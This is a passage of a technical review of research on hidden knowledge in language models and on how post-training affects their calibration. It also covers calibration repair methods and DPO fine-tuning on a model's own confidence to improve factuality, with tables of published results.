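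K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge external if the scores use only the model's token probabilities, and internal if they can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external one.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions had answers that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The candidate answers for each question included the 1,000 sampled answers, the answer at temperature zero and the reference answer, which they had to add by hand for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which candidates were correct.

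The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, used those answers as positive examples, and sampled wrong answers to the same questions as negative examples.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

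| Score | Top-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Probability adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group, tied with Volvo Buses | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465, which is below 0.5 but far above its score for any other answer.

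The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so even without a probe, the models could recognize correct answers better than they could produce them.

On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Based on agreement among sampled answers, the model would appear unable to answer these questions.

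The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, while none of the external scores involved training. Part of the 40% may come from that training, and a model fine-tuned to judge answers might close some of the gap. The models were also fairly small, and all had been through post-training, so the study can't establish whether pre-training or post-training left the knowledge hidden.

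The gains from using this knowledge were modest:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 21.2% |
| Probe's favourite among the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever there was one among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy would have risen another 8.3 points if the models had produced the correct answers that the probe would have picked. The last row shows that the models also produced many correct answers that the probe failed to pick. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some were lucky guesses.

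This limits what a model can learn from its own samples. If a developer samples several answers to each question and trains the model to prefer the best, the training can make a rare correct answer common. But it can't directly reward a correct answer the model never writes, such as "Volvo Buses."

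## What post-training does to calibration

Most of the evidence that language models are calibrated comes from base models, which few people use. In most published comparisons, a base model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, but the post-trained version of the same model is overconfident. How well factuality fine-tuning can use a model's latent knowledge therefore depends partly on whether post-training destroys that knowledge or only distorts the confidence values that express it.

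### Why rewards make a model overconfident

Take the earlier example of a calibrated model that gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The log loss is lowest if the model keeps these probabilities. Now suppose that reinforcement learning pays a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the three answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, its expected reward is

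0.6q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.1q₃.

Every percentage point of probability moved from the second answer to the first adds 0.003 to the expected reward, however much probability the first answer already has. The expected reward is therefore highest when the first answer has a probability of 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time.

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to some number β times the KL divergence between the two models. The best distribution then multiplies each original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's average reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, the probabilities become 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1%. This improves the accuracy of sampled answers from 46% to 59%, but the model now gives its top answer 97.5% of the time, and that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

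DPO uses a log loss, but applies it to judges' choices between responses rather than to the responses themselves. This can turn a moderate preference among judges into near certainty in the model. If judges prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the model's odds of writing A instead of B by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

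A further problem with RLHF is that it uses a reward model as a proxy for the truth. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training on such a reward teaches a model to sound sure, which can distort its stated confidence even if the probabilities of its answers stay the same.

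Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration, even though it keeps the log loss, which gives more reason to expect calibration to survive. The loss now rewards matching exemplary responses, whose writers usually knew the answer or looked it up, so a model that has not learned a fact still learns to answer in the same assured way. Fine-tuning datasets are also small, and developers often go through them several times, which can cause overfitting. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration.

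### Models before and after post-training

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model they had trained from one of their base models, using RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. It looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 made its calibration fairly good on three evaluations.

The example above suggests why one temperature could be enough. A temperature of 4.5 returns the sharpened probabilities of 97.5%, 2.4% and 0.1% to about 60%, 26% and 13%. On an easier question, where the base model gives two answers 90% and 10%, the same training would raise the 90% to 99.996%, and the same temperature would bring it back to 91%. This works because the reward in the example favours answers to which the base model already gave a high probability. A reward that favoured some answers for other reasons, such as their length, would change the probabilities in ways that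 no temperature could undo. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the ECE was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. The post-trained model's ECE was still lower than that of many open models tested since.

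Factors other than post-training also affect how overconfident a model is. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. It reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers it gave a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the answers it gave that probability.

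None of these results separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues separated them by comparing three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a supervised fine-tuned version called Zephyr, and a version of Zephyr trained further with DPO. On sampled agreement, the DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two. Their theory predicts this because only the DPO stage stops using the log loss on text. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the DPO model had also had more training than the other two.

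Their wider evaluation found that post-trained models were typically overconfident. When the models reasoned step by step, however, they were underconfident on the school maths problems in GSM8K and overconfident on harder maths.

The most useful numbers come from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They also ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns.

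| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Wrong answers, tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 26% |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from the tuning rather than the template.

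The last column shows how bad some of these errors are. A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, and an overconfident model's ECE can't be higher than that. Both Gemma models are almost at this limit. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their figures as covering all four options, but errors this large only make sense for the chosen answer.) Because of the limit, an accurate model can look better calibrated just by making fewer mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models beyond the effect of this limit.

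A constant forecast that gives every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy would have a Brier score of 0.24 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B. The model's own confidence scores 0.42. Confidence taken at face value did worse than the constant forecast in four of the six tuned models but better in all six base models.

### Whether the knowledge is lost or distorted

If post-training pushes every confidence towards 100% but keeps their order, the model's confidence can still be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and mapping each confidence to its measured accuracy can restore calibration. If post-training raises the confidence of wrong answers above that of right ones, the model's confidence no longer shows which answers are right, though a probe might still find that information in the activations.

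GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, according to 1cademy's *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training*, a page of course notes. Accuracy is a rough first indication of how much knowledge a model retains, so the tenfold rise in GPT-4's calibration error on MMLU probably doesn't mean that it lost much knowledge.

Repairs by temperature scaling are better evidence, because a single number fitted for a whole test contains no information about which answers are right. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted one temperature per model on labelled MMLU questions. The ECE fell from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 23.8% to 5.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Giving every answer about the same confidence can also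 produce a low ECE, but the Brier score improved too, for example from 0.388 to 0.326 for the Qwen model. Most of the miscalibration in these tests was therefore in the overall scale of the models' confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh whose title states a similar result, that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are correct.

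There is also evidence of some real loss. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 70B and found that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the ranking of answers by confidence. They measured ranking by a model's accuracy on only the questions it is most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs. This measure, which they call AUC, differs from the AUROC because it also depends on how many answers are right overall.

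How much knowledge seems to be lost also depends on how one measures confidence. In the example with β = 0.1, training raised a 60% confidence to 97.5% and a 90% confidence to 99.996%. Token probabilities still separate these two questions clearly. But if one samples ten answers to each question, all ten will agree in 78% of runs for the harder question and almost always for the easier one. Sampled agreement is then 100% for both, and raising the temperature after sampling can't change a confidence of 100%. Users of commercial models often have no access to token probabilities, so the information may look lost to them even though the model still has it.

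### Asking the model to state its confidence

Since rewards distort the probabilities of answers, Tian and colleagues tried asking models to state their confidence instead. They tested five RLHF models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. As a baseline, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. They then tried several prompts for stated confidence. In one, they asked the model for its two best guesses and the probability that each was correct, and counted the guess it rated more probable as its answer.

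The table gives the results on TriviaQA for the baseline and for this two-guess prompt.

| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | AUC, sampled | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.869 | 0.894 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.025 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.915 | 0.875 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.049 | 0.882 | 0.918 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.060 | 0.865 | 0.815 |

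Stated confidence cut the calibration error by about 40% to 70%. This surprised Tian and colleagues because they had not fine-tuned any of the models to report confidence. Despite the lower error, stated confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust for only two models. It ranked answers no better for GPT-4 and worse for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

Asking for more than one guess greatly improved calibration on harder questions. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 with one guess, 0.140 with two and 0.056 with four. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they have to consider alternatives before answering. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence did not help. Phrases such as "highly likely" worked about as well as percentages, once Tian and colleagues converted them to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

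Stated confidence was still poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA. With two guesses, all five models had an ECE above 0.3, and GPT-4's ECE was more than ten times what it was on trivia. One likely reason is that the models state high confidence in most of their answers, which roughly matches their accuracy when most answers are right but far exceeds it when many are wrong.

Wei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA fit this explanation. They asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each) to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were right more often when they stated a higher percentage, but all four consistently overstated their confidence. The larger model in each pair was better calibrated than the smaller one.

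SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and most of those responses came from versions of GPT-4. Selecting questions this way makes similar models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

Wei and colleagues also measured sampled agreement and found that the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, the top answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. OpenAI had trained this model with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, so it is an exception to the rule that reward training ruins the calibration of sampled agreement. The reasoning may be the cause. If a model recalls different things each time it reasons about an obscure fact, its final answers will vary even if it is almost certain of each one when it writes it. No one has tested this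 explanation on o1-preview, and it would not apply to models that answer immediately.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat templates mark which text the model wrote, and in June 2026 Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported that a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the template marks the answer as its own. They showed the six tuned models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They tested all four options of each question both ways.

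The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 points for a stated percentage and 26.8 points for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Calibration was also worse, with ECE higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. The confidence differences were smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

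This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, which would favor the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat having given an answer as evidence that they were confident in it. In ordinary use this is partly justified, because an answer a model chose is more likely to be right than a random option. But in the multiple-choice experiment, the experimenters put every option into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The experiment therefore shows that placing an answer in the assistant's turn raises the models' confidence in it, but it probably exaggerates the effect on answers they really gave. The prompts also differed slightly, as one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

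The effect also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, where the models were 7.5 to 19.6 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how they reported confidence.

Stated percentages were very badly calibrated in the same study. With the chat template, the tuned models' ECE for them was between 0.41 and 0.71. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but they asked only about the answer a model preferred, while this study asked about all four options, three of which were wrong. For answers in the assistant's turn, the models' confidence in the four options of a question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method, instead of 100%. A model can thus report a sensible figure for its best answer and still give figures that are far too high for the alternatives.

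The experiment leads to a simple remedy that requires no training. After the model answers, one can copy its answer into a new prompt as if the user had proposed it, then ask for a confidence estimate. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by up to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. It doesn't change how confident the original reply sounds to the reader.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct token probabilities. It requires questions with known answers, and a temperature that works on those questions may not work on others. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* on four open models already trained with RLHF or DPO. The figures below are calibration errors on multiple-choice questions.

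| Model | No repair | Temperature fitted on similar questions | Temperature fitted on other data | Calibration-aware fine-tuning on other data | CALM on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

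Fitting a single temperature on questions similar to the test left a calibration error of only 0.02 to 0.06, but fitting it on a general collection of instructions and responses made calibration worse for two of the four models. A single temperature therefore can't be counted on to work as well as it did for Kadavath and colleagues, whose three evaluations were all fairly similar.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning adds a term for calibration to the training loss. Xiao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to restore the calibration that preference training had damaged. It did poorly in Jin and colleagues' tests, reducing calibration error considerably for Mistral and slightly for Llama but roughly tripling it for Vicuna. Even when they used it to train the models on questions like those in the test, the error stayed near 0.24 for all four models, although accuracy rose. Jin and colleagues were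 promoting a competing method, but four of the five authors had also worked on calibration-aware fine-tuning, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

Jin and colleagues' new method, CALM, trains the model on the usual log loss while adjusting a scale and a shift for each token in the vocabulary. It chooses these adjustments to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out questions, without using the answers. CALM had a lower calibration error than the unrepaired model in all four cases. But it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and temperature scaling on similar questions was still better for every model. Spreading out probabilities makes a model less confident, and that goal alone sets no limit on how far to spread them. Jin and colleagues rely on the log loss to limit this, and they picked the training settings that gave the lowest calibration error.

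### Using the base model as a reference

Luo and colleagues' method needs no labelled questions because, if the base model is calibrated, its confidence can serve as a target for the model post-trained from it. An earlier version of the idea, called DACA, takes only the questions that both models answer the same way and chooses the temperature at which the post-trained model's probabilities best match the base model's.

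The restriction matters because post-training also changes some answers. Suppose the base model gives 1853 a probability of 50% and 1867 a probability of 30%, and the post-trained model correctly answers 1867. Matching the base model would lower the post-trained model's confidence in 1867 to 30%, which is too low if post-training has improved such answers. If both models answer 1867, they are either both right or both wrong, so the base model's confidence is a reasonable estimate for both.

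DACA thus ignores every question on which the models disagree. To use these questions too, Luo and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of the models into probabilities for the four options. On questions where the models' final answers agreed, the probabilities stayed similar throughout, and the post-trained model was simply more confident. Where they disagreed, the probabilities diverged sharply at some intermediate layer, after which the post-trained model tended to settle on its answer unusually rigidly. Their method, Dual-Align, chooses a temperature with two goals: making this later process resemble the base model's, and matching the base model's final probabilities. The weight of each goal depends on how sharply the models diverge on a question.

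The results on MMLU, in percentage points of ECE, were:

| Model | No repair | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

For two of the three models, Dual-Align did about as well without labels as a temperature fitted with them. For Llama, matching only the final probabilities on all questions reduced the error only slightly, from 10.8 to 10.3 points, which supports treating disagreements separately.

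This is direct evidence that a base model's calibration can be useful after post-training. The method still adjusts only one temperature, so it doesn't change which option the model chooses, even when that option is false. It also requires access to the base model and to the activations of both models, which developers have but users of commercial models usually don't. The result also depends on how well calibrated the base model is, and Gemma 3 27B's base version had the highest ECE of the six that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

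### Released models in 2026

Developers of the leading models rarely publish the measurements needed to follow this up. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Every report gave results on dozens of ability and safety tests, but none reported calibration. They cite the 2023 GPT-4 report as a notable exception that later releases did not follow. The September 2026 review is meant as an illustration and doesn't cover every release.

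Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most tests in these reports already provide the data for the missing calibration scores, since an ECE or a Brier score requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer. Long replies are harder to score because it is unclear what counts as one prediction. They also stress that a report should specify which kind of confidence it measures, since a model can have calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. Users and other programs that read a model's replies see only the text, not the token probabilities.

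Independent tests give a partial picture of recent models. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, stated higher confidence in its own answers, which shows that its stated confidence was still unreliable. But in Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, withholding answers that a second attempt contradicted removed far more wrong answers than right ones for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement between attempts therefore still helped separate these models' right answers from their wrong ones after post-training.

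## Fine-tuning a model on its own confidence

If a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, developers can train the model on that confidence instead of paying people to check facts. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* because human checking is slow and expensive. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one short biography written by a model, and another team had paid about $2,000 to check 505 of them.

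### From one claim to a preference

Tian and colleagues worked with short biographies of well-known people and short answers to medical questions. For the biographies, they proceeded as follows:

1. Sample ten biographies of each person at temperature 1 from Llama-1-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims and rewrite every claim as a question.
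3. Have Llama-1-7B answer each question 20 times, and group the answers that match.
4. Score each claim by the share of answers in the largest group, and score the biography by the average over its claims.
5. Compare every two biographies of the same person, and mark the one with the higher score as preferred.
6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs with DPO.

Suppose a biography says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. Of the 20 answers to "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", 11 are 1955, which is correct, six are 1951 and three are 1953. The claim scores 0.55, the share of the most common answer. If the biography's only other claims, about his birthplace and his instrument, score 0.85 and 1, its average is 0.80. A biography with just those two claims would average 0.925 and be preferred.

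A biography with the correct year would lead to the same question and so, apart from sampling noise, to the same score of 0.55. The training therefore rewards the model for choosing topics on which its answers agree, not for choosing the better answer on a given topic. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in the conference version of the paper, also called *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They treat each claim as the result of a query to the model's knowledge, and they want the model to make queries likely to lead to correct claims.

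The confidence score depends heavily on how GPT-3.5 words the questions. An ambiguous question such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" lowers agreement among the answers regardless of the model's knowledge. Yes-or-no questions are a worse problem, because the score measures only how often the answers agree with each other, not whether they support the claim. If a response wrongly lists hair loss as a sign of some disease, and the model answers "no" 18 times out of 20 when asked about it, the false claim still scores 0.9. Some of the medical examples in GPT-3.5's prompt are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the signs of breast cancer include a lump.

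Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set give at most 13,320 pairs, and fewer if some scores tie. The medical set has 150 conditions, with six questions about each and six answers to each question, which gives at most 13,500 pairs.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues also built pairs using an outside reference. FactScore uses a fine-tuned Llama-1-7B to check whether a Wikipedia article supports each claim, and the share of supported claims replaces the average confidence.

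### The DPO loss

DPO lowers the following loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = −E[ log σ( β log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy, in this case one already supervised fine-tuned on all the sampled responses, good and bad. The number β controls how far the model must move from the reference to satisfy a preference.

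Before DPO starts, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the difference inside σ is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall when both responses become less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

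The truthfulness scores don't appear in the loss, so a biography that wins by 0.80 to 0.79 counts as much as one that wins by 0.9 to 0.4. Because the same response wins every time a pair comes up, the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the odds of the preferred response grow. With human judges who agree only 80% of the time, by contrast, the loss is lowest at finite odds.

### Where the improvement came from

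In the paper's headline result, factuality tuning cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-chat, the RLHF version of Llama 2. Both figures are for the model trained on Wikipedia checks. For the model trained on confidence, the reductions calculated from the paper's results are about 39% and 19%.

The 2024 version's test sets cover 125 people instead of 59 and 100 medical conditions instead of 50. The next table shows how much Llama 2's error rate fell in both versions, calculated from the reported shares of correct facts. It also compares the tuned models with Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning alone, which is the fairer comparison because that model was also trained on the same two tasks.

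| Version and source of preferences | Biographies, against chat | Biographies, against supervised | Medical, against chat | Medical, against supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Wikipedia | 58% | 65% | 40% | 41% |
| 2023, confidence | 39% | 48% | 19% | 19% |
| 2024, Wikipedia | 47% | 62% | 50% | 49% |
| 2024, confidence | 4% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

(The abstract of the 2024 version gives 53% for biographies, but its results table implies 47%.) On the larger test set, the confidence-trained model loses almost all of its advantage over Llama-2-chat on biographies, but it still makes clearly fewer errors than the supervised model.

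Tian and colleagues took all the answers for measuring confidence from Llama 1, so these Llama 2 results are not quite a test of self-training. Only the Llama 1 results show what a model can learn from its own confidence. The following table shows the number of facts per response before and after confidence-based DPO.

| Llama 1 | Correct, before | Wrong, before | Correct, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
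| Biographies, 2023 | 13.78 | 12.16 | 10.59 | 2.94 |
| Biographies, 2024 | 13.54 | 6.54 | 9.74 | 2.42 |
| Medical answers, 2023 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 12.31 | 6.88 |
| Medical answers, 2024 | 9.96 | 6.86 | 11.51 | 5.56 |

On biographies, the model improved mainly by leaving things out. In the 2023 version, the number of claims fell by almost half, from 25.9 to 13.5. About 74% of the net reduction were wrong claims, compared with the 47% we would expect if the model had dropped claims at random, so the confidence signal did help it choose which to drop. The tradeoff was worse in the 2024 version, where the average biography lost 4.1 wrong claims and 3.8 correct ones.

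The Wikipedia-trained model avoided this tradeoff. In the 2023 version, its errors on biographies fell to 3.75, while its correct facts rose slightly to 14.81. With an outside reference, the model can learn which claims are true even when its own answers disagree.

On medical questions, the 2023 model wrote more correct facts but also slightly more errors, which rose from 6.31 to 6.88. The share of correct facts rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%. In the 2024 result, correct facts increased and errors fell. The trouble with yes-or-no questions may partly explain why confidence worked less well here than on biographies, though neither version tests this.

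The confidence-based method improved chat models less. When Tian and colleagues applied it to Llama-2-chat, the share of correct facts rose from 77.4% to 79.5% on biographies and from 61.9% to 62.7% on medical questions.

### Human checks and ablations

FactScore graded all these results and was also used to choose the training pairs for the Wikipedia version, so that model could have learned to score well on FactScore without becoming more accurate. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues hired people to check Llama 1 responses against Wikipedia, 25 per model. By their count, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The confidence-based version had no human check, but GPT-4 counted the errors in its responses, and those counts generally rose and fell with FactScore's. This version also needs a human check less, because FactScore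 had no part in choosing its training pairs.

The 2023 paper compares several ways to compute confidence, each with 12 sampled answers per question. One variant needs less computation because it skips the questions and just resamples the names in the original text, or the noun phrases for medical answers. Another replaces the largest group's share with entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over all the groups. The table shows the share of correct facts after training.

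| What the model resampled | Grouping of answers | Confidence measure | Biographies | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or noun phrases | Matching words | Largest group | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers to questions | Matching words | Largest group | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Answers to questions | Matching words | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | Largest group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
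| Answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |

Turning claims into questions helped a great deal on biographies. Surprisingly, simple word matching beat GPT-3.5 as a way to group the answers. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, missing some answers that mean the same thing, whereas GPT-3.5 errs in both. A consistent error does little harm when only the order of the scores matters.

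However, differences of a few points in this table mean little. The paper's main confidence-based model, with 20 answers per question, scored 78.3% on biographies, lower than the best model in this table scored with 12.

The 2024 version also tries expected confidence, which is a calibrated model's chance of being right when it samples its answer. If the model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the other 30%, its expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, while the largest group's share is 0.70. For Llama 1, the largest group's share worked slightly better than expected confidence on both tasks.

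### The assumption behind the score

To justify using confidence as a stand-in for truth, Tian and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues and their own earlier paper, *Just Ask for Calibration*. Neither paper tested sampled agreement in a base model as small as Llama-1-7B. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024) studied a closer case in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*. They found that the sampled agreement of Llama-2-7B had an ECE between 0.06 and 0.18 on five question sets, averaging 0.125. Together with the later results of Nakkiran and colleagues on base models, this makes the assumption reasonable as an approximation.

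DPO doesn't need calibrated scores, only scores that rank the more truthful response higher. But a biography's score is an average over claims about different topics, so confidence has to be comparable across topics. The model in the first section was right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, but its confidence was 70% on both. Training it on its own confidence would not favor history over chemistry. If its confidence on chemistry were 80%, training would favor chemistry, where it is wrong more often.

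For the same reason, the method can reduce only the errors that the model is unsure about, and it can even make confident errors more common. If 16 of the 20 answers repeat a myth, that claim scores 0.80, while an obscure true claim on which the answers are divided might score 0.40. When two responses differ only in these claims, training favours the one with the myth.

The paper includes an example of such errors in a biography of the film director Greta Gerwig, which Llama 1 wrote after confidence-based tuning. The biography states without hedging that *Lady Bird*, released in 2017, came out in 2012, and wrongly gives Gerwig the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

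### Scoring by self-evaluation

Agreement between answers depends on what a model tends to write, but a model can often recognize a correct answer that it rarely produces. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces agreement with P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a claim is true. The method also splits each response into claims and turns the claims into questions, but it then averages P(True) across the claims and trains with DPO on the result.

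They found that P(True) was overconfident in Llama-2-7B and did a poor job of separating correct from incorrect answers on hard subjects. Its AUROC was 0.80 on common-sense questions, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions and 0.51 on TruthfulQA. So they first trained the model to judge answers better, using questions from Wikipedia and BIG-Bench with known answers. This raised the AUROC to 0.60 on medical exam questions and 0.59 on TruthfulQA.

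The results on biographies, in facts per response, show how much that extra step mattered:

| Training | Llama 1, correct | Llama 1, wrong | Llama 1, share correct | Llama 2, correct | Llama 2, wrong | Llama 2, share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.70 | 16.92 | 30.7% | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| DPO on sampled agreement | 10.98 | 21.33 | 30.9% | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| DPO on P(True) | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.3% | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
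| DPO on P(True) after training the judge | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.3% | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

When the model's judgment was untrained, the share of correct facts rose by only 0.6 points for Llama 1 and 2.2 points for Llama 2. Most of the improvement came after training the judge, which required known answers, though not to the test questions. Counting the whole gain as knowledge the model drew from itself is therefore misleading.

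The second row shows a rerun of Tian and colleagues' method. The rerun increased the number of both correct facts and errors, and left the share of correct facts almost unchanged for Llama 1. In the original result, the model instead wrote fewer claims of both kinds. Zhang and colleagues note that they had far fewer training prompts, which may explain the difference, but the method is evidently sensitive to such details.

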